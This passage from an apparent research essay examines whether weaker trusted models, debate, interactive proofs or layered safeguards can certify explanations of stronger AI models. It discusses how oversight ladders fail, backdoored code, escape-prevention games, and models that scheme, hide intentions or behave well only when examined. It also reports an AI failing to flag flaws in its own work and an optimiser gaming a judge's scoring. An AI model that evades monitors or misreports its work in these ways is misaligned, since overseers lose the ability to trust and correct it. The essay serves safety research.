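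A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format Zeng tried, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%. For the small model, ordinary prose with an instruction to preserve every detail worked best overall. A fixed form with named fields lost more facts in the first rewrite but the fewest in later rewrites.

Zeng then replaced one name with a wrong one after the small model's third rewrite. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and caused no detectable damage to the other facts. No relay could have restored the right name, because nothing else in the message revealed it. Similarly, a later judge can't correct a false verdict if nothing else in the report reveals the error, so it needs the original snippets too.

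The good results for the strong model may not carry over to judging. Zeng cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such collapses happen when each stage has to transform the content instead of copying it. Judges transform content when they turn snippets into verdicts and verdicts into summaries. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), where models repeatedly translated the same text, distortion grew with the length of the chain, and adding languages or models often made it worse. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an earlier experiment on rumours and found that messages lost their meaning faster without an instruction to be accurate.

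### Oversight as a series of games

The most detailed attempt to predict how a ladder would perform is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

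Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

Each model had separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general capability rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to be flat among models too weak to play it, then to rise in a straight line with general capability, and to flatten again once models played as well as the game allowed. They first tested this on a counting game where players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the models' ratings followed the expected curve.

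The researchers then fitted curves to four oversight games. They used the straight section alone when the data didn't justify the flat ones.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one secret Mafia member through discussion and votes | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
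| Debate | A judge must choose the correct side after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden change that makes a program fail on one chosen input | Both sides improve, attackers faster but from a lower level | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, opponents change little | 9.4% |

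In the Backdoor Code game, stronger attackers did better because they produced more working backdoors. The overseer was no less likely to detect a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it.

The percentages in the last column come from a calculation that Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. It divides the 400-point gap into n equal steps. In each step, a trusted model oversees one that is 400/n points more capable, which then becomes the trusted model in the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the calculation multiplies the steps' probabilities of success. The researchers tried between 1 and 20 steps and reported the best result.

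These results are poor, and the 51.7% for Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. The blog version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* adds that success falls to almost zero at gaps of around 1,000 points. Debate should instead level off near 50%, because the judge can still guess.

They are also rough estimates. The models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap depend on the lines continuing beyond the data. The experiments date from early 2025, and newer models might change the slopes.

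Even if each ladder is good, the risk of failure accumulates when a laboratory has to build a new one for each new model. Engels and colleagues define a half-life, the point at which the chance of having had no failures falls to one half. If each new ladder fails with probability 5%, independently of the others, the half-life is 13.5 ladders. A laboratory with four new models a year would reach it in a little over three years.

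#### How many links are best?

The calculation has an optimum because shorter steps make each link safer but create more links that can fail. Suppose a judge's role gives it a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, perhaps because it has access to activations that the opponent can't alter. The laboratory needs it to cover a gap of 400 points in general capability. On the standard Elo curve, the results are:

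| Links | Gap covered by each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 points | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 100 points | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 50 points | 0.88 | 0.37 |

With one link, the judge's role advantage exactly cancels the gap in strength. With two, each judge keeps 200 points of its advantage, which more than makes up for the extra link. Beyond two, each judge gains too little to make up for the added link. Even a judge facing an opponent no stronger than itself wins only 91% of the time, so shortening the steps can't make any link safer than that.

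Without the role advantage, adding links lowers the probability of success, from 0.09 with one link to 0.06 with two and 0.02 with four. Engels and colleagues prove that a single link is always best in such an even game when both sides gain skill at the same rate. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of links approaches one for every 174 points of the gap, or about two for a gap of 400.

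In this example, improving the judge's position helps much more than adding links. If the judge's role gave it an 800-point advantage, a single link would hold with probability 0.91. A laboratory might therefore gain more by letting its judge run experiments on the subject model than by inserting another model between them.

#### What the games leave out

The nested calculation assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won a game against it. But a reviewer who finds a backdoor in a program has learned that its author is dishonest, and even finding no backdoor wouldn't show that the author will be an honest judge. A ladder of certified explanations needs evidence about B that shows why it would judge C honestly, and none of the games tests this.

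The four games also have clear winners. Unit tests and a chosen input show whether a backdoor works, and the Mafia player's role is known. Nobody has a similar record of which explanations of a strong model's features are true. Researchers also prompted a model to defeat the overseer in all four games, but an explainer can write a false label without trying to deceive anyone.

Without the missing evidence, we can't tell whether judging explanations is easier or harder than the games suggest. It could be easier because a judge can compare a label with recorded activations, which an opponent in a debate would have an incentive to hide, but the judge also has thousands of chances to make a serious mistake. The games also don't measure whether a person could understand why the overseer won, and a laboratory needs to know this if its staff must act on the explanation.

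### How simplicity drifts

By the invariance theorem, an explanation's description lengths for any two readers differ by at most a constant. In a chain, these constants add up:

|K_n(E) − K_P(E)| ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

K_P(E) is the length of explanation E for a person, and K_n(E) is its length for the last of n judges. The constant c₁ limits the disagreement between the person and the first judge, c₂ limits the disagreement between the first and second judges, and so on. These differences can add up, so the person and the last judge can be far apart even when each neighbouring pair agrees closely.

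Suppose two explanations, X and Y, fit the evidence equally well. Everyone needs 40 bits for Y. Each judge in the chain has a few concepts that the previous one lacks, and they shorten X by 12 bits each time:

| | Person | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 | 60 | 48 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Y | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each judge differs from its neighbour by at most 12 bits, but the preference changes from Y to X at the third judge. For the fifth judge, X is less than a third as long as Y, although for a person it is almost twice as long. If X took 7,200 bits for a person instead of 72, a chain with more links or larger differences could end with a judge that rates X as simple even though no person can follow it.

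The sum is only an upper limit, so the real drift may be smaller. Roytburg and colleagues found that small models largely agreed on whose reasoning was easiest to use, which suggests that language models have much in common. If so, most of the gap may lie between people and the first judge, and further judges would add little. But those small models were similar in ability, whereas each step up a ladder uses a more capable model, which is more likely to have concepts that the models below it lack.

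Explanations may also change as models rewrite them for one another. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) had models pass texts along a chain and tracked their difficulty, length and tone. Biases too small to matter in a single text could build up over many rewrites and push texts towards a particular style. The experiment used older models and didn't involve explanations, but a slight preference for technical wording could build up in explanations the same way.

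Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions written for a small verifier were also easy for people to check. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one link. If their prover had then become the verifier for a stronger model, the stronger model would have learned to write for the prover, and a laboratory would have to test again whether people could follow its solutions. The laboratory should compare the explanations each judge prefers with what people can use, because a judge's agreement with the judge below it would not reveal the drift shown in the table.

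### Do small steps preserve trust?

Supporters of ladders argue that small steps make them safe. Each judge has to assess a model only slightly more capable than itself, on tasks only slightly different from those it has already handled. An honest judge will also try to keep its successor honest, and it can correct problems before they grow. People would then only need to make sure that the early models weren't faking, and could leave the later links to the models.

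Whether errors build up depends on that correction. Suppose each link adds one unit of drift, in honesty or in judgement. Without correction, twenty links add twenty units. If each judge also removes half the drift it inherits, the total never exceeds two units.

But a judge can only remove drift that it detects. If B's standards have slipped, B may not detect that C's have slipped in the same direction. Supporters suggest using several different judges at each level, which should make different errors and catch each other's. The evidence on shared errors makes this less promising, particularly for the strongest models. Zeng's relays also show that a chain can preserve information very well and still do nothing to correct an error if no one in it can consult the original.

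Critics make a more basic objection, that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Suppose A correctly certifies the labels of two features in B. One is active when nobody seems likely to check an answer, and the other makes B leave details out of its answers. Both have innocent uses. But if B has learned to leave out details whenever nobody seems likely to check, it conceals information in a way that neither label describes. A judge that sees one label at a time would have no false label to reject. Splitting the work between judges has the same weakness, because some conclusions require one reader to consider a lot of evidence at once, and a short verdict leaves some of it out.

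Critics also doubt that a ladder would get past its first levels, since a useful model might already be able to scheme. If A found signs of deception in B, the laboratory could train B until the signs disappeared, but it might not know whether it had removed the deception or only the signs.

The objection about safe parts shows that evidence for each link isn't enough and that somebody also has to test the whole chain, but it doesn't prove that ladders fail. The argument for small steps seems fairly strong for competence, because people can measure at each level whether a judge still recognises false labels. It is much weaker for honesty, because a dishonest B has a strong incentive to behave well while A examines it, and a smaller step from A to B doesn't remove that incentive.

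### Where people should check

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's computation to its written reasoning, then to an outside monitor. Each link has its own limits, and people can audit the system at each one. They don't have time to check every link equally, so they should choose checks that don't rely on the chain's own verdicts.

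In a relay, it is best for the staff to audit a sample of the labels that the last judge accepts, because the error rate there already reflects every earlier mistake and every correlation between judges. The audit takes no longer with five judges than with two. It doesn't show which judge made a mistake, so the staff should keep each judge's verdict and use those records to trace the errors back.

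An ordinary audit sample is much less useful for finding out whether two judges share blind spots. A sample of 500 might contain only 10 false labels. If each judge misses 10% of false labels, both would miss an average of 0.1 of those 10 if their errors were independent and 1 if their errors were identical, so the staff could hardly tell the difference. With 200 known false labels, the averages would be 2 and 20. The staff could collect known false labels from earlier audits or plant some, though planting is less reliable.

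A ladder has no equivalent of the final audit, since people may be unable to judge the top model's verdicts. Instead, they can repeat the planted-defect test at each level by training copies of the next model to deceive and checking whether the judge's certified explanations expose them. This would provide at least some basis for a figure like 0.95. But if the judge exposed 19 of 20 defective copies, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%, and five links at that rate would all hold only 24% of the time.

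People can also shorten the chain for part of the work. A could judge some of C's easier labels directly, and the staff could read any where A and B disagree. This would catch some of B's false verdicts without relying on B's honesty, though only on labels that A can understand.

To limit the drift in simplicity, the staff could try using a sample of certified explanations themselves at every level. They might read an explanation, predict when the feature will be active on new passages, and record how long that took. If their predictions get worse or take much longer from one level to the next, they are losing the ability to check what the judge accepts, even if every judge still rates the explanations as simple. The staff should run this test before the certified model becomes a judge, because its verdicts would then begin to determine which explanations they see.

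## Who else could certify explanations, and who favours which arrangement?

A weaker trusted model is only one possible certifier. The laboratory could instead give its staff AI assistants, ask a strong model to judge, or have the trusted model write the explanations itself. It could also replace the judge with a mechanical test, or set up a protocol that makes false claims easy to expose. Each arrangement asks people to trust something different and has its own costs:

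| Certifier | What people have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker trusted model | That it is honest, and errs on unread labels about as often as on audited ones | A new audit for each subject model |
| People with AI assistants | That the assistants don't mislead them | Human time for every explanation |
| Strong model or a peer | The kind of model that needs explaining | Computing, but little human time |
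| Trusted model as explainer | That it understands the subject model | Probably less accurate explanations |
| Mechanical test | That the test measures what the explanation claims | Experiments, and the work of designing them |
| Protocol | That every false claim has a known chance of failing | Several checks for each claim |

### People with AI assistants

An assistant could pick out the snippets where a label seems most likely to fail, and let the staff judge the label. If this cut the time per label from five minutes to two, checking all 10,000 labels would take 333 hours instead of 833. But the total would still grow with the number of labels, and a million would take about seventeen working years.

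Assistants can also mislead the people they help. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who checked facts using a language model's explanations worked faster but accepted wrong answers when the explanations were convincing. In another experiment it cites, critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The laboratory should therefore probably ask its assistants for objections to a label rather than reasons to accept it.

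### The strong model or one of its peers

A strong model is more likely than a weak one to understand the difficult labels. The subject model itself could be the certifier, but a laboratory that could trust its verdicts would have much less need to explain it. A similarly strong model from another developer has no obvious reason to protect the subject model, although the strongest models tend to make the same mistakes.

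A strong model may also be a poor critic of its own work without intending to deceive anyone. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a 2026 news article, reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model hadn't flagged but identified immediately when asked about them directly. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, blames reinforcement learning, which can penalise a model for pointing out faults in its own work. This suggests that the laboratory could use a strong model's objections but give its approval little weight.

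### Should the trusted model write the explanations itself?

If the trusted model wrote the explanations, no untrusted explainer could plant a false one, but the trusted model might not be able to explain the subject model well enough.

The best evidence comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to label the features of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using existing labels as examples. One explainer was a copy of the subject model, and the others were different models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Each received a feature as if it were a word in its prompt and wrote a description of it. The researchers then tested the explainers on new features, and on whole activations and differences between activations, which they had not seen in training. The simulation scores were:

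| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the subject model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned first | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

The copy outperformed a model nearly nine times its size. It also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final performance, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. For the last row, the researchers first trained a simple conversion from the subject model's activations to the larger model's. This closed the gap on features and narrowed it elsewhere, so much of the copy's advantage came from sharing the subject model's internal representations.

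*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. That seems right, but a laboratory choosing an explainer can use the advantage whatever its cause.

Similarity to the subject model doesn't always matter more than ability. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict how a subject model's answer to a multiple-choice question containing a hint would change if the hint were removed. Llama's predictions about itself were exactly right 18% of the time, while Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 33% of the time.

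*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed on whether models know things about themselves that other models don't. For example, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

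On balance, these results favour having the trusted model judge the strong model's account instead of writing its own. A weaker model has neither the subject model's representations nor its ability, which would limit it as an explainer, but it can still compare someone else's account with recorded activations and experimental results. This conclusion is partly an extrapolation, because Li and colleagues did not test a much weaker explainer on a much stronger subject.

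The strong model's account still needs checking. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the copy and left the subject model unchanged, so if the subject model is untrustworthy, the copy may be too. Training can also produce reports that look like self-knowledge but aren't. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on examples led to "causal bypass", in which a model's report doesn't depend on the internal signal it is supposed to describe. Altering that signal during training reduced the problem. A laboratory could alter the signal in the same way when it tests an explanation, and check whether the report changes.

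### Experiments as mechanical checks

A causal intervention changes something inside the subject model and measures what happens to its output. Activation patching is one common kind. Suppose an explanation claims that a certain activation carries the identity of a city. An experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and record its answer, "France".
2. Run it on "Rome is the capital of" and save the activation in question.
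3. Run the first prompt again, but replace its activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the new answer with the original.

If the answer changes to "Italy", the activation affects the answer as the explanation predicts. In symbols, where x is the first prompt, h its activation and h′ the activation saved from the second prompt:

effect = d(M(x), M(x with h replaced by h′))

M is the subject model and d is any measure of the difference between two outputs. A program can carry out the whole experiment, so nobody has to trust a judge to read the result. The experiment takes only two extra runs of the subject model.

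People do have to trust the step from the explanation to the prediction. "This activation carries the identity of the city" gives a clear prediction, but "the model is being evasive" could fit many outcomes. An explainer that writes its own predictions might choose ones that are almost certain to come true. Patching can show that an activation matters without showing that the description of it is right. The activations for Paris and Rome differ in everything the model associates with the two cities, so swapping them might change the answer because the local languages differ. A judge or a person has to propose further experiments to tell these possibilities apart.

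Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues for combining judges with mechanical checks and letting a mechanical rejection overrule a judge's approval, but never the reverse. Wahi draws on experience running systems that rewrote prompts to improve their scores. In one case, an optimiser deleted a judge's entire scoring guide. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The reference scores came mostly from a model tuned to match people. The 3s were slightly closer to those scores than the earlier ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty guide.

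The failure was partly mechanical, so a fixed rule is not necessarily a good one. Wahi also suggests planting cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. The laboratory could add features made of random numbers and check that their labels fail. Wahi's report is one engineer's account of small test sets, made up mostly of legal documents, but the rule about rejections would be easy to adopt.

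### Explanations that nobody needs to understand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to go further and replace the English description with a mathematical kind of explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, which proves properties of software.

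ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a blog post from late 2022, sets out the plan. Researchers first define exactly what counts as an explanation. One algorithm then searches for explanations of important behaviours, and a second checks whether a given explanation accounts for a particular instance of the behaviour. ARC's example is a model that predicts a smiling human face will appear on a camera. It usually predicts this because a person is standing there, but it could also do so because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. If the usual explanation doesn't cover a new case, the second algorithm can raise an alarm without anyone understanding either explanation.

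If an algorithm checks explanations against a definition, the explanations don't have to be simple enough for people to understand. ARC gives the example of an explanation with up to 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3 has, which no one could read. People would have to trust the definition and the checking algorithm instead, but they could examine both once and reuse them.

The hard part is finding the explanations. ARC hoped that finding one would take no more computation than finding and running the model. If so, a laboratory could search for explanations while training the model. But an explanation can be longer than the rules it explains. The Game of Life is a simulation in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Those rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining one regularity in the simulation may require a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC had neither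 a strong argument that the search is feasible in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

ARC has since adopted a more measurable goal. According to Shallow Review's research summary, *Heuristic explanations*, ARC now aims to predict properties of a network's outputs with accuracy certifiably at least as good as sampling those outputs. This could matter most for dangerous behaviour too rare to show up in a sample. But a laboratory can't yet use this approach to certify that a strong model isn't deceiving people.

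### Protocols with guarantees

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. As in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier games, the protocol should be complete and sound, but here both conditions are probabilistic. Completeness requires that an honest prover be very likely to convince the verifier of any true claim, and soundness requires that any prover have at most a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

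Classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption to model a person who questions a language model. They call the aim verifiability without transparency, because the person checks the claim without seeing how the model arrived at it. Their example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and in each round picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a check done correctly finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says.

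Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the verifier performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes a round with a probability of at most:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The verifier starts with an evidence value of 1, divides it by q̄ after each pass, and rejects the claim after a single failure. It accepts when the value reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even when the prover adapts its answers to earlier questions.

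#### Which explanations qualify?

A feature label can meet these conditions if the laboratory first turns it into an exact claim about fixed records. Suppose the laboratory records a feature's activity on 1,000 snippets and calls a label false if it is wrong on at least 100 of them. A false label is then right on a randomly drawn snippet at most 90% of the time, so q is 0.9. If the verifier is right 99% of the time, the false label's maximum chance of passing a check, q̄, is 0.901. Requiring 29 passes in a row limits the chance of accepting a false label to 5%. But if every verifier mistake led to a rejection, even a perfect label would have only a 75% chance of passing all 29 checks (0.99²⁹). To raise that to 97%, the verifier would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

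A circuit explanation could qualify too if it predicted the results of a fixed list of interventions. According to Zhang and colleagues, claims do not qualify if they concern how a program behaves on every possible input or if they lack a usable definition of truth. Someone would first have to turn the claim "The model is softening bad news" into a list of predictions that a verifier can check. The guarantee would cover only that list, so people would still have to decide whether it captures the original claim. Checks on recorded snippets also would not rule out errors on new text.

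Another problem with using a weaker model as the verifier is that an audit shows only its average error rate, while soundness requires a limit on errors that holds for every strategy an explainer might use. If the verifier always accepts a certain kind of wording, an explainer could use that wording for every false label. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a model as a verifier only if its chance of passing a false claim has a limit that holds for every strategy.

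In their experiments, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers, without the random checks and fixed threshold that the proofs require. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval there gave no reason to believe an answer. Before using its own judge on difficult explanations, a laboratory would need to find out at what level of difficulty the judge's approval stops being evidence that an answer is correct.

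### What debate adds

Debate is a less formal way to expose false claims. Two strong models argue for different answers, and a weaker model or a person decides between them. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on questions that only the debaters had the information to answer. Model judges chose correctly 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% in simple tests without debate.

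Some of this gain may have come from the judge hearing evidence it had been missing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate when the judge could see the whole problem. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings, and had no clear effect in the other two.

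Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without verifying it. One of these pairings used the smallest judge, a model with 4 billion parameters. Five pairings are too few to confirm that these conditions matter, but a laboratory could test for both before relying on a critic. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so a long debate may be unnecessary.

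A critic of an explanation could propose a test that nobody else had thought of. If the explainer describes a feature as "dialogue by fictional villains", a critic could object that the feature might respond to falsehoods instead, and suggest testing it on a false statement in a news report. The judge could then have someone run the test, so it would not have to decide who argues better.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but hearing a single adviser didn't help. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved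 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

Weak judges may need a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers worked through their disagreement and gave the judge their agreed conclusion. This format beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones. It also removes the opposition that makes debate attractive as a safeguard, so if both advisers share a mistake, or a reason to hide something, the judge hears only one side.

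### The hope of handing the work to AI

Some researchers expect AI to take over most of this checking eventually, whatever procedure is used. The best-known is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic. In 2023 the team set out to build an automated researcher with roughly human ability, because its leaders believed people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Transformer reports that Leike still hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. He considers building such a model much easier than aligning superhuman AI directly, and says each new generation of leading models is better aligned than the last.

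In similar proposals for "passing the buck" to AI, people make one generation of AI trustworthy enough to take responsibility for the next. The argument is that small steps preserve trust. A model that judges explanations would be a modest early case, because people would design the process and the model would do a narrow task within it. An automated researcher, by contrast, might choose the questions, run the experiments and decide what the results mean.

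The strongest reply comes from Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, who argues that good behaviour in limited chatbot roles is "very little evidence" of how models will act when they are more capable and independent. Leike conceded part of this in January 2026, when he said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Others doubt that companies would use AI researchers mainly for safety, since most of their human researchers work on making models more capable.

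### Can people verify the first AI they rely on?

A more basic objection is that the first trusted AI has no trusted AI to check it. Carlsmith, who thinks automating alignment research will be crucial, has himself raised the concern that an AI capable and powerful enough to help substantially could also take power from people, so people would need to have aligned it already to use it safely. Herd also worries about honest mistakes, because people will find it harder to notice when a model is wrong if it sincerely overrates its own work and becomes more persuasive.

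The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark that shows whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently. Such a benchmark is hard to design because alignment research often has no known correct answers to check against, and because a model that recognises the test may show only the behaviour its examiners want to see.

This objection is strongest against relying on a general AI researcher. Supporters of delegated certification can reply that their first AI only has to compare labels with snippets, so it may be too weak to plan a deception. Carlsmith's dilemma applies only if every model capable enough to be useful is also dangerous. A safe model may be capable enough to check ordinary labels, but checking explanations of how a strong model conceals its aims could require a dangerous one.

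Greenblatt gives a different reply, which doesn't depend on finding a safe first model. If AI progress speeds up, he says, "you don't have better options". This may be a reason to prepare for a handover, but it isn't evidence that a particular model deserves trust. People who accept the objection could also conclude that companies should slow down until they can verify the first model.

### Several safeguards instead of one certificate

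Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, doesn't expect anyone to verify the first AI with high confidence in time. In *Putting up Bumpers*, he compares safety measures to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers would examine a model with many methods, including interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring after release. If one method found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.

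Bowman believes that about half a dozen well-built methods could catch dangerous misalignment in models of roughly human ability. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and out of the internal features people can read, and tell real opportunities from tests. He accepts that no single method is reliable enough and largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

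In such a plan, the judge's verdicts would be one source of evidence among several. If the judge certified a false label, monitoring might still reveal what the label had hidden. But the methods aren't fully independent, because a misleading label could also cause an interpretability audit to miss a dangerous feature. Bumpers therefore reduce how much depends on certification, but it is still needed.

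Bowman himself raises the most serious objection. Each time developers change the training and test again, they risk selecting a model that evades the tests. Suppose every retrained model is still misaligned, and each testing method misses the problem 30% of the time, independently of the others. Two methods would both miss it 9% of the time, so there would be a 61% chance that at least one of ten successive models passed. With six methods, each model would have a 0.07% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 100 passed would be only 7%. Bowman similarly thinks that developers with many excellent methods might repeat the process thousands of times, while those with two or three could fail after a handful of attempts.

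These figures depend on the methods failing independently, which is hard to establish. Bowman proposes that researchers who know all the methods try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If they succeed, the developers learn what to improve, but a failure is weaker evidence because there are many kinds of misaligned model they didn't try. He also expects the approach to become unreliable once models are substantially better than people at reasoning about safety. By then, he hopes AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves.
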